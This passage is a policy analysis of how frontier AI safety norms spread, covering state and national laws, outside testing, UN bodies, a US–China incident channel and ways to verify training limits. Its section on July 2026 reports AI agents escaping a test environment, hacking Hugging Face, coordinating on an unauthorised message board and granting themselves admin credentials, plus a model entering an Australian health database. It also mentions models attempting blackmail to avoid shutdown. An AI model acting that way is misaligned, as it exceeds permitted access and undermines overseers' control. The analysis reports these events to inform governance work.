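The practice of publishing frameworks has spread quickly partly because it required little more of the leading companies than they had already promised. The laws do add to those promises, because a company can now be fined in California for ignoring its own framework.

Three US states passed frontier AI laws in ten months. California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December, after lawmakers agreed to bring it closer to California's law. RAISE takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in most cases in California. Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026. Bills were pending in Michigan and Massachusetts when CSIS completed its comparison.

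This is the closest any group of governments has come to a cascade on frontier AI. New York also borrowed from California, which is direct evidence that one adoption influenced another. A rising count alone would not provide that evidence. But three states out of 50 is a small start, and the federal government could reverse it. In December 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light national law that would override them. Depending on its wording, such a law could make the United States a national adopter or remove the rules states already have.

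The EU's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine companies for breaking them a year later. Models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations face the strictest rules. That threshold is a tenth of California's, which most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below. The Commission can also designate smaller models that it considers dangerous. Developers of these models must test them, reduce severe risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The code of practice explains how a company can meet these duties. Most leading American developers signed it, but Meta refused and Elon Musk's xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security.

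South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, uses the same threshold as California, 10²⁶ operations of training compute. Developers of models above that level must assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, set up a system for handling safety incidents and send the results to the science ministry. The government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. Japan's 2025 AI law relies on voluntary cooperation and contains no penalties.

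China began regulating generative AI in August 2023, before any of these laws took effect. Companies that offer it to the public must assess its security and register it with the internet regulator, which focuses mainly on politically sensitive and illegal content. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed safety commitments drawn up by a national industry alliance. These rules and commitments show that Beijing is willing to control its developers, but they do not require companies to publish a framework for catastrophic risks.

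### Outside testing is still voluntary

Lawmakers have repeatedly considered requiring outside testing, then dropped the idea. The first version of New York's RAISE Act included this requirement, which companies fiercely opposed, and the final text left it out. California legislators added an outside testing requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. The EU's AI Act does not require outside evaluators, but its code of practice asks signatories to use them unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find a qualified evaluator.

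Illinois went furthest with SB 315, which requires large developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An annual audit can reveal that a company neglects its own procedures, but it does not stop the company from releasing a model that no outsider has tested.

The US government came close to adopting a stricter rule in 2026. In April, Anthropic restricted the release of a model called Mythos, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, then said the administration was considering an order allowing the release of future models only "after they've been proven safe". The order that followed in June made safety testing voluntary, according to CSIS. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government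 body, now has agreements to test models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release.

Five of the leading American developers have accepted government testing, although no law requires it. No such arrangement existed in 2023, but either the developers or the government can end it. Chinese regulators can already keep a public AI service off the market. If they used that power to test for dangerous capabilities as well as forbidden content, China could adopt the norm of government testing sooner than the United States.

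Governments have at least created bodies that could do the testing. Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes around the time of the Bletchley summit. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) records that the EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada had established similar bodies by early 2025. Nine countries and the EU launched an international network of institutes in November 2024, without China.

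Several of these bodies have since dropped "safety" from their names. Britain's institute became the AI Security Institute, the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and in December 2025 the network took a name that refers to measurement and evaluation. The work continued, and the American body's agreements now cover more companies, so the new names are weak evidence that governments have abandoned testing.

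A more serious limitation is that evaluations cannot yet certify that a system is safe, a view Scholefield and colleagues quote from the British institute itself. Small changes in how testers word a question can alter the results, and nobody can anticipate every dangerous ability. Legislators might reasonably hesitate to make a release depend on such tests, although this uncertainty is also a reason not to leave the testing to the developer.

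### The escape of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, whose platform developers use to share AI models and data. Agents are AI systems that use software tools to carry out long tasks by themselves. OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, and two independent research firms released theirs the same day (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*).

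The agents were taking cybersecurity tests, including ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities without help. The agents ran on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model, and the research model did most of the hacking. OpenAI says the agents were trying to complete the tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The agents also coordinated through an unauthorised message board.

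CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the behaviour first appeared in OpenAI's research environment in May, more than two months before the breach. In a separate test, another internal model found material for making digital signatures that earlier agents had left behind, and used it to give itself a new administrator's credential. OpenAI's investigators found that training may have encouraged such conduct. Axios reports that in one training run, agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit parts of their environment.

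OpenAI concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment (making a model pursue what its developers intend) as of security. This matters for regulation because a more secure test environment would address only the security failure.

Australia's prime minister disclosed a second case on 23 September. During an internal exercise in June, an OpenAI model had entered non-public parts of the country's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a government health database. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records.

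The candidate norms would have covered these incidents poorly. Testing before release might not have covered the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, because OpenAI used it only internally. The EU's AI Act exempts research and testing on models that a company has not yet put on the market. California's SB 53 treats loss of control as a critical safety incident if it causes death or injury, but nobody was hurt. Lawyers could argue that other parts of these laws apply, but legislators wrote the laws mainly for released models and far worse disasters.

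A duty to warn other governments fits the Australian case best. An American company's model had entered a foreign government's computer system, and there was no international rule on who had to tell Australia or how quickly. Chernobyl exposed an equally specific gap in 1986, though it did much more harm. Governments had adopted a convention on warnings five months later, but in the five months since the Hugging Face breach, no group of governments has opened negotiations on an equivalent for AI.

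### The US–China incident channel

The two critical states, the United States and China, have begun direct talks on AI. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to set up a government dialogue on AI. The agreement was expected to end a two-year freeze in direct talks on AI safety, according to aisafetychina's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Officials held a first session during trade talks in September, China's commerce ministry said, as reported in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

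After Xi's state visit to Washington ended on 25 September, both governments announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a communication channel for AI incidents. They had already agreed in May to talk, so the escape in July cannot have started the process. It may have helped to put incidents on the agenda, but the timing alone does not prove that.

ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which differ in small ways. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using a term Trump prefers to "artificial intelligence", while the Chinese text keeps "AI". The White House said the next exchange would take place by November 2026. The Chinese government said it would take place in November, and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) gives the same month.

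Neither announcement explains how the channel will work. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) lists what was still missing from public statements in mid-November:

- who will staff the channel
- which incidents are serious enough to report
- what either government should do after an alert.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that the United States and China should each be able to warn the other quickly about a serious incident involving its own models. He also expected their dialogue to cover pre-release checks on advanced systems and human authority over consequential decisions. China's public summary mentioned neither of those topics, so they may be American hopes rather than an agreed agenda.

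The missing definitions could make the channel useless or even harmful. Christopher LaRoche, cited by EconoTimes, warns that without shared criteria one government could mistake a technical accident for an attack. If an AI agent from an American laboratory broke into a Chinese ministry's network, a prompt call might calm the situation, but only if the officials who answered knew what the call meant and had reason to believe it. The 1986 nuclear convention dealt with part of this problem by specifying what information a warning must contain and requiring each state to name a contact point.

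The channel is also limited to Washington and Beijing, so it would not have helped Australia even if it had existed in June. The two governments could later open it to others or use its procedures as a draft for a wider agreement, but they have announced no plan to do either.

It is unclear whether the November round took place. The two governments had announced no date by 17 November. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two days later, and Trump told reporters that they had discussed AI, according to AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). By early December there was no public report that officials had held the round or called it off. The officials could have met privately, although governments that want credit for a dialogue usually announce it. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

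The September agreement was still a notable step because both critical states accepted in principle that an AI accident in one can be a legitimate concern of the other. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but that some experts valued it for creating working groups that could keep disputes from escalating.

### Red lines and training limits

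Four nuclear-armed states have said that people must stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France took this position first. GZERO Media's *Keep the nuclear codes away from that robot* reports that an American official, Paul Dean, invited China and Russia to do the same in May 2024. That November, Chinese President Xi Jinping and President Joe Biden agreed that AI should never have the power to launch a nuclear war. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* says that five years of unofficial meetings between American and Chinese specialists laid the groundwork for this agreement.

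The promise to keep the use of nuclear weapons under human control is the most advanced red line on AI, and both critical states have made it. It is also the easiest kind to accept, because no government has an obvious wish to give that decision to a computer. No treaty backs the promise, and other states have no way to verify it. It covers a single military use, so it has little bearing on how companies build frontier models.

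The EU bans certain civilian uses of AI, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour. The ban exempts military and national security uses, so it falls short of a red line that binds the state itself. There is no agreed prohibition on systems that could escape human control. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, calls this absence the main global deficit in AI governance.

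Limits on training exist only as proposals. Scholefield and colleagues review proposals that would start close oversight at levels between 10²¹ and 10²⁵ computing operations, including one that would prohibit training above 2.5 × 10²⁵. California's law applies from 10²⁶ operations, four times that level, and requires developers to publish documents and report incidents. Governments have thus borrowed compute thresholds from the proposals without adopting the limits on training that the thresholds were meant to support.

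### More signatures, less safety

Declarations have spread much faster than laws. Governments have held four large AI summits since 2023, and the number endorsing each summit's closing statement has roughly tripled over that time.

| Summit | Date | Endorsed the main statement | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park | November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul (ministers' statement) | May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No |
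| Paris | February 2025 | About 60 | No | Yes |
| New Delhi | February 2026 | Nearly 90, including some international organisations | Yes | Yes |

Governments did not endorse the same norm at each summit, although on these figures alone the summits would seem to have passed the one-third mark between Paris and New Delhi. The Bletchley statement warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. The Paris meeting was called the AI Action Summit and the New Delhi meeting the AI Impact Summit, and their statements gave much more space to investment, access and economic development. Chesterman notes that many attendees described the Paris summit as a trade show.

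The New Delhi statement's broader subject helps explain why more countries endorsed it. A poor country with no AI industry has little to gain from a statement about testing frontier models, and much more from one about sharing the technology's benefits. The number of endorsements therefore cannot count as support for any of the five candidate norms. None of the four statements is binding.

The wider membership did correct an imbalance. In 2024 a UN advisory body counted the states taking part in seven leading AI initiatives. According to Chesterman, only the G7 members belonged to all seven, and about 100 states belonged to none. The rest of the world was unlikely to quickly adopt norms that a few rich countries had written for themselves.

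States have been slow to ratify the only multilateral treaty devoted to AI. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain and the EU signed on the first day, and others, among them Canada, Japan and Switzerland, followed within months. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including three from Council of Europe members. It received none in its first year, whereas the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child gained 65 parties within 13 months of its adoption.

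Even ratification would do little for frontier safety. The convention protects human rights, democracy and the rule of law when public authorities use AI. It lets each party decide how to deal with private companies and exempts national security. The Biden administration signed it for the United States, and the Trump administration has shown no interest in ratifying it.

### The United Nations

Declared support passed the one-third mark in March 2024, just over four months after Bletchley, when the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI without a vote. The United States had drafted the resolution, and more than 120 states had co-sponsored it. But it did not cover military AI and assigned no specific duty to any developer or government, so it expressed a principle rather than a norm.

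In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two permanent bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence has 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity (UNRIC, *AI explained*). The Global Dialogue on AI Governance gives governments a regular place to discuss the panel's findings. When the Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026, 117 states voted in favour and only the United States and Paraguay voted against.

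The co-chairs of the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence, the journalist Maria Ressa and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, presented its first findings to reporters at the United Nations shortly before the first Global Dialogue, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The panel's *Preliminary Report* (2026) describes its mandate as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", which means the panel can establish what is known about a danger but cannot tell governments to adopt a particular rule. The panel found more than 40 AI governance frameworks and ethical guidelines around the world, according to UN India's *AI explained*, and observed that hardly anyone tests whether they work.

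AI has become a standard subject for world leaders. In September 2026, about two-thirds of the statements in the General Assembly's annual debate (128 of 194) mentioned it, compared with five delegations four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). But a speech that mentions AI may be asking for data centres rather than safety rules, and the speakers' main concerns included fair access as well as control. The count is therefore good evidence that governments are paying attention to AI, but little evidence of how many would accept an obligation.

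The Security Council held its first meeting specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI on 23 September, the same day Australia disclosed the intrusion into its health database. France, which held the Council's presidency, arranged the ministerial briefing and argued that AI was giving more people access to dangerous knowledge about cyberattacks, biology and chemistry. The UN panel had described the Hugging Face breach in detail days earlier.

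The briefing put loss of control over AI on the UN Security Council's agenda, but it created no obligations, and the United States resisted anything stronger. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The Center on International Cooperation describes the American and Chinese positions as opposites.

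At a meeting with Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump repeated the American objection to global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control. Both leaders had accepted a bilateral incident channel eight weeks earlier, so the American objection does not rule out every international commitment, but it makes an agreement between the two governments more likely than a treaty open to all.

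## Which conditions for rapid spread does frontier AI meet?

Frontier AI meets several conditions for rapid spread, but mainly for the norms that would restrain developers least. Publishing safety frameworks and warning other governments about incidents impose little burden and resemble rules that states already accept. Verified limits on training meet hardly any of the conditions. The United States rejects global control of AI, and China resists limits that would stop it from catching up, so neither critical state supports the stricter norms.

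Six of the conditions come from Finnemore and Sikkink, who collected them from earlier research: a clear rule, an issue involving bodily harm to innocent people, a fit with existing norms, respected early adopters, a receptive moment in world politics, and support from critical states. The history of arms control suggests two more: compliance that demands little of states, and a workable way to check it. Finnemore and Sikkink offered their conditions as hypotheses for others to test, and scholars drew many of them from norms that had already succeeded. Meeting a condition makes rapid spread more plausible, but nobody knows by how much.

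### A clear rule

Clear and specific norms tend to do better than ambiguous ones. Campaigners for red lines have found it easier to agree that AI needs limits than to specify them. In September 2025 a coalition of scientists, former politicians and campaigners launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the UN General Assembly. Blog Watch's *AI red lines* counts more than 200 signatories, including ten Nobel laureates and nine former heads of state. The coalition asked governments to agree on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026 but left governments to choose them. With less than a month to go, there is no such agreement.

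Leaving the red lines undefined helped attract a broad coalition, but it gave governments nothing specific to accept or refuse. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) covers seven areas, including the manipulation of children, autonomous weapons and the control of critical infrastructure. A single treaty could hardly cover them all. Some of the campaigners have since narrowed their aim. In September 2026 they published AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), which urges governments to limit recursive self-improvement. That is more specific, but developers already use AI in their research, so a rule would have to define how much human involvement is enough.

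The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, has proposed a more vivid test. He said that AI that escapes its testing environment, or blackmails developers to avoid being switched off, "is AI that is too powerful" (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). This test is easy to understand, but a developer would learn that a model had crossed the line only after it did so. Models from more than one company have already attempted blackmail in published tests, so a strict reading would rule out models that companies now sell.

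The clearest candidate for rapid spread is a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed to the UN Security Council on 23 September. No government defends developing such weapons. According to Chesterman's review of a book by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, Maas thinks that banning particular AI techniques rarely works, because most also have harmless uses. He prefers to regulate dangerous capabilities.

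Incident reporting needs a shared definition of an incident. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio asked for one at the same Security Council meeting. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked there for a system to classify incidents. GCSP suggests a list that includes theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), autonomous cyberattacks that cause harm, and significant loss of control. Agreeing on such a list looks easier than agreeing on red lines, because listing an event only obliges a company to report it.

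A limit on training can be an exact number, but that number goes out of date. If better methods made training three times as efficient each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ two years later. A fixed cap would allow models far more capable than its drafters intended. GCSP reports a proposal to set the threshold for the most powerful systems between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ operations and to review it as algorithms improve. Regular reviews would keep the threshold relevant, but each one would reopen the negotiation.

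### Bodily harm to innocent people

The political scientists Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink argue that norms spread especially well if they protect vulnerable or innocent people from bodily harm, above all when few steps separate the cause from the injury. Landmines fit this description, because a soldier lays a mine and a child steps on it. The gravest dangers of frontier AI involve more steps. For example, a company trains a model, someone gets around its safeguards and uses it to make a pathogen, and people fall ill after that person releases it. Campaigners also have no victims of such an attack to show, and the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July injured nobody.

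Harm to children comes closer to meeting this condition. American parents have sued chatbot companies over the suicides of teenagers who had confided in the chatbots. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that norms against smoking and drinking may have grown stronger once people learned about second-hand smoke and the effects of alcohol on unborn babies. Sympathy for children could strengthen AI norms in the same way, but it would more naturally lead to rules on chatbots than to rules on how companies train their most capable models.

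Price doubts that the nature of the harm decides a norm's success, pointing out that chemical weapons are no more terrible than other weapons that remain legal. Two other cases support his doubt. Autonomous weapons kill people and still have no treaty. Governments agreed to limit CFCs even though the route from a spray can to skin cancer is long and invisible. Shocking injuries probably matter most when a campaign has to overcome strong resistance, so their absence is a bigger problem for training limits than for incident reports, which officials could agree on with little public pressure.

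### Fit with existing norms

Most of the candidate norms resemble rules that states already accept for other technologies. UN Secretary-General António Guterres made this comparison at the Security Council on 24 November, saying that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because "we acted to hold their makers to account" (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). Outside testing resembles the approval of new medicines, and a duty to warn resembles existing duties to report nuclear accidents and disease outbreaks. A red line on biological weapons would add to a treaty that nearly every state has joined. Training limits have the weakest precedents, since states have seldom capped the size of a civilian research project.

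Campaigners can improve a norm's fit by changing how they describe it. Opponents of female genital mutilation made little progress while they called it "female circumcision", because many societies value male circumcision. They gained support after they renamed the practice and presented it as violence against women. French Foreign Minister Jean-Noël Barrot tried something similar in September, when he compared the present moment to the dawn of the atomic age. His analogy makes inspections seem natural. But nuclear rules also let a few countries keep weapons that are forbidden to everyone else, and many developing countries fear a similar bargain over AI.

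American officials connect AI with different values. In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, presented a Declaration on AI Opportunity at a summit of partner countries in Washington. Prokerala's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) quotes him calling for "innovation sovereignty", by which he meant giving entrepreneurs and researchers room to make the next breakthroughs. A government that accepts this description will see a limit on training as a threat to its independence, even if it would never see drug trials that way.

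### Respected early adopters

Norms spread more easily from states that others regard as successful. The EU and South Korea adopted the first binding rules. On 21 September 2026, leaders of more than 20 countries called for binding safety measures for advanced AI, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). The United States and China were not among them, according to The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026).

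The twenty-one countries make up about 11% of UN members, and the rules they have declared support for don't yet exist. But they are spread across several continents, which matters because governments often follow their neighbours, as they did with the UN women's convention. The group's weakness is that states tend to look to the United States and China as models of success in AI, and a country can admire European rules while wanting an industry like America's. Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports that French President Emmanuel Macron told the General Assembly that the world needed to be able to audit AI models, and also that France intended to join the race to build the most advanced ones.

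The United Nations can give campaigners a platform. Türk asked the countries that develop AI and supply its industry to agree on red lines, and he plans to approach companies directly. Guterres has asked for common baselines for frontier systems, common methods for checking risks, and independent oversight. Neither official can commit governments to these measures, and Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026. Britain may have more influence when it leads the G20 in 2027. Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband told the Security Council that Britain would put AI at the centre of the G20's discussions and seek a single set of global safety standards. The G20 includes both critical states, but it works by consensus.

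Some of the most prominent promoters of norms on frontier AI run the companies that the norms would restrain. Altman told the Security Council that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can align, monitor and control them. This requirement would shift the burden of proof onto developers, as the landmine campaign shifted it onto armies. Amodei asked for common standards for testing models and a way for states to verify each other's commitments.

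Their support makes it harder to dismiss the danger as a fantasy of outsiders. Miliband argued that governments could not ignore such warnings "because they are right". But companies may also want rules that bind their competitors, as American makers of CFCs did. Chesterman observes that technology companies increasingly accept regulation in theory while opposing specific proposals. The companies also disagree with one another. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, told the Council that the greatest danger was an imbalance of power between the few companies that control advanced AI and everyone else. He wants more open-source tools, which anyone can use and change, and his company distributes them.

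Anthropic has offered the most concrete example of restraint. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and said that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

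The direct effect of Anthropic's training delay is probably tiny. *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), from the research group AI Futures Project, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research, and its competitors are free to carry on. The delay could still matter as an example, because a company that has waited can more credibly ask others to wait, and a government that wants a limit can point to a leading developer that accepted one voluntarily. For such delays to become a norm, competitors would have to follow, and those that did not would have to face criticism.

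Amodei is poorly placed to persuade China, however. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that he called for a slowdown in an earlier essay, published on 12 September, but also warned that everyone would be in serious danger if China took the lead. Chinese officials have reason to suspect that a limit proposed on those terms would protect America's lead.

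### A receptive moment

Wars and economic crises can discredit old ideas and make governments look for new ones. Chesterman argues that major change in global institutions requires a crisis: the two world wars led to the League of Nations and the United Nations, and the IAEA followed the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The Hugging Face breach was a far smaller shock than these. Only three of the ten technological shocks considered earlier produced a new treaty text or a formal pledge within a year.

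The breach coincided with a surge of attention to AI, which dominated the General Assembly in September. *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasts President Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" with the position of other leaders, including Xi Jinping. Such isolation can put pressure on a government, although the United States has tolerated it over landmines for almost 30 years.

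Other circumstances are less favourable. The human rights treaties gained many parties when the Cold War ended, but the United States and China are now competing more intensely. Disputes among allies also make agreement harder. Delegates at the military AI summit in Spain in February said that uncertainty about relations between the United States and Europe made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements (Dawn, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, 2026). Many governments also worry more about missing out on AI than about losing control of it. South Korean President Lee Jae Myung, for example, warned in his General Assembly speech that AI could deepen inequality between countries.

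Current conditions favor modest agreements on AI incidents because these need little trust. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing quoted by Lim and Kok, says that an alert system only requires the United States and China to acknowledge that they share vulnerabilities. A limit on training would have to hold even though rivalry makes each government want to train larger models.

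### Low cost to adopters

Frameworks and incident reports take some of developers' staff time and occasionally embarrass them. A duty to warn costs governments little money, but it could reveal weaknesses in their computer systems to a rival. Testing takes time. GCSP notes that developers would give the government up to 30 days of access to certain models before release under the voluntary arrangement that Trump ordered in June 2026. A month's delay is tolerable for most products, but it is harder to accept for a company whose competitor could release a similar model first.

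Some red lines require governments and companies to give up more than others. Governments lose nothing by banning AI-designed pathogens, which they already forbid, but requiring people to remain in charge of AI research could slow the work that leading companies most want to automate.

Training limits would require far greater sacrifices. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* projects that capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle will exceed $700 billion in 2026, much of it on infrastructure for AI. A strict cap would reduce the value of that investment, and a government would also fear giving up a military advantage. Most states have no frontier developer, so they could endorse a cap without directly giving anything up, but their endorsement would not directly limit any frontier training.

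### Workable checking

Researchers have worked out in some detail how states might verify a limit on training, but nobody has shown that the methods would work between rivals. Most proposals start with chips. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of specialised chips, which are expensive, consume a lot of electricity and come from very few factories. Inspectors could count the chips, require their owners to keep them in known data centres, and check how the chips are used.

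The last step is the hardest. Yonadav Shavit proposed one way to do it in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model it was training. Inspectors would sample some of the chips and ask the developer for a record of the training run. They would then repeat short segments of the run to check that the record was genuine and matched the fingerprints. A secret run would leave fingerprints that matched no declared record.

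Later work adds more layers, so a cheat would have to defeat several at once. Mauricio Baker and colleagues describe six in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). One relies on security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three depend on people, for instance through whistleblower programmes. They conclude that states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI, but that engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of the tools. In 2026, Shih, Song and colleagues reached a similarly cautious conclusion about the United States and China.

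*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Aaron Scher and colleagues, proposes a much stricter scheme. A coalition led by the United States and China would track AI chips, limit the size of training runs and forbid some kinds of research. Scher and colleagues think this would work with 2025 technology, but they warn that new training methods could weaken it and concede that the political will does not exist.

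Small errors in reports of computing use could conceal large training runs. Under Dean and Larsen's plan, companies would publish how they use their computing power, and with strong auditing these reports might be accurate to about 6%. For a company with a million chips, 6% is 60,000 chips. If each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a reasonable figure for Nvidia's H100, they would reach 10²⁶ operations in about seven weeks. That error may be acceptable in a scheme to slow a company's overall progress, but it would be too large for a ban on any single run above 10²⁶ operations.

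Three other problems remain:

- A state could use chips that inspectors don't know about, whether smuggled or made at home.
- The later stages of training can look like ordinary use, because the model spends much of its time producing answers, as it does for customers.
- Inspectors who learn enough to verify a run might also learn trade or military secrets.

As with chemical weapons, they would be looking for forbidden work inside private facilities that mostly do legitimate work.

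The other norms are easier to check, though the checks are far from complete. Anyone can see whether a company has published a safety framework, but outsiders can't easily tell whether its staff follow it. Outside testing is itself a check, provided the company hands over the model it intends to release. Incidents inside a laboratory may leave no trace that outsiders can detect, whereas radiation from Chernobyl reached Sweden. Delangue suggested requiring companies to share full records of what their agents did, which would help investigators after an incident but might expose private data. Red lines are hardest to check when they concern governments' own secret programmes.

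### Support from critical states

The United States opposes most international rules on AI. Trump told the General Assembly in September 2026 that his country "totally rejects" what he called a globalist scheme for controlling AI, according to Global Times. He promised to promote the technology rather than hold it back, while watching it closely. The next day his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that worries about control were no reason to pause development or create new global structures, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026).

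The US position is settled. Kratsios had told the Council a year earlier that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI", as quoted in Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. He repeated the message in New Delhi in February 2026, arguing that AI could not lead to a brighter future under "bureaucracies and centralized control" (Daily Tribune's *U.S. ‘totally’ rejects global AI governance* (2026)). CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* finds further reasons in the administration's objections, set out in its AI Action Plan, to burdensome regulation, cultural agendas that conflict with American values, and growing Chinese influence over international bodies. The administration would rather make American technology the global standard by exporting it.

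*Norm Antipreneurs and the Politics of Resistance to Global Normative Change* (2017), edited by the political scientists Alan Bloomfield and Shirley Scott, explains why such resistance is often effective. Opponents of a new norm usually have the advantage of defending existing arrangements. Campaigners have to persuade many governments to act, while opponents need only create doubt, delay a decision or use a veto. AI companies may develop what they like unless a law stops them, so a stalemate favours those who want to continue and gives them time to build more capable systems.

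Bloomfield distinguishes between actors who oppose a norm outright, those who accept part of it and reshape it, and those who promote a rival norm. The United States currently does all three. It rejects global governance, accepts testing before release as long as it stays voluntary, and promotes its own declaration on opportunity. This leaves some room for agreement, because an administration that tests models already has the staff and methods that a compulsory rule would need.

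Russia's position could also be an obstacle. 尚 and 谭 (2026) report in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* that Russia's representative wanted each state to set its own controls and any international dialogue to rest on consensus. Russia is not a leading developer of frontier AI, but a consensus rule would let it block a text, as it has in the talks on autonomous weapons.

China sounds more welcoming. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as not opposed to oversight within the UN framework. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council that every country should be free to choose its AI technology, warned against exclusive blocs and "digital hegemony", and urged countries to promote open-source models. But Lim and Kok report that Beijing objects to measures that could stop it from catching up with the United States. A cap that froze both countries at their present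 level would do that. China also risks little by supporting UN oversight as long as American opposition keeps the idea from being tested.

In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai. Chinese officials present it mainly as a way for developing countries to share in the technology. It would join many existing AI governance bodies. Tallberg, Erman and colleagues' *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) described AI governance as a set of partly overlapping arrangements with no central institution. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) lists several forums that met within about six weeks that year, including a G7 summit, the UN's Global Dialogue and a conference of the UN's telecommunications agency.

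Rival institutions can slow a norm by letting governments choose the body with the weakest requirements. They can also make a rule seem to belong to one bloc, which was enough to stop some Americans from switching in the experiment with pictures of Trump and Biden. But competing bodies can also try different versions of a rule and copy what works. Women's suffrage spread without any single organisation in charge.

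The effect probably depends on the norm. If an American-led group and a Chinese-led one each required companies to report incidents, the two sets of rules would do some good even if they differed. Limits on training would need one set of inspection results that both governments trusted, and two rival inspectorates would make that harder.

### Does it help that so few companies matter?

Optimists point out that very few organisations can build frontier AI, so negotiators would have few parties to satisfy and inspectors would have few sites to visit. American private investment in AI was nearly $286 billion in 2025, more than 23 times China's reported $12.4 billion, though Brookings notes that the Chinese figure leaves out much state-directed funding. Nvidia designs most of the leading chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines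 that print the finest circuits.

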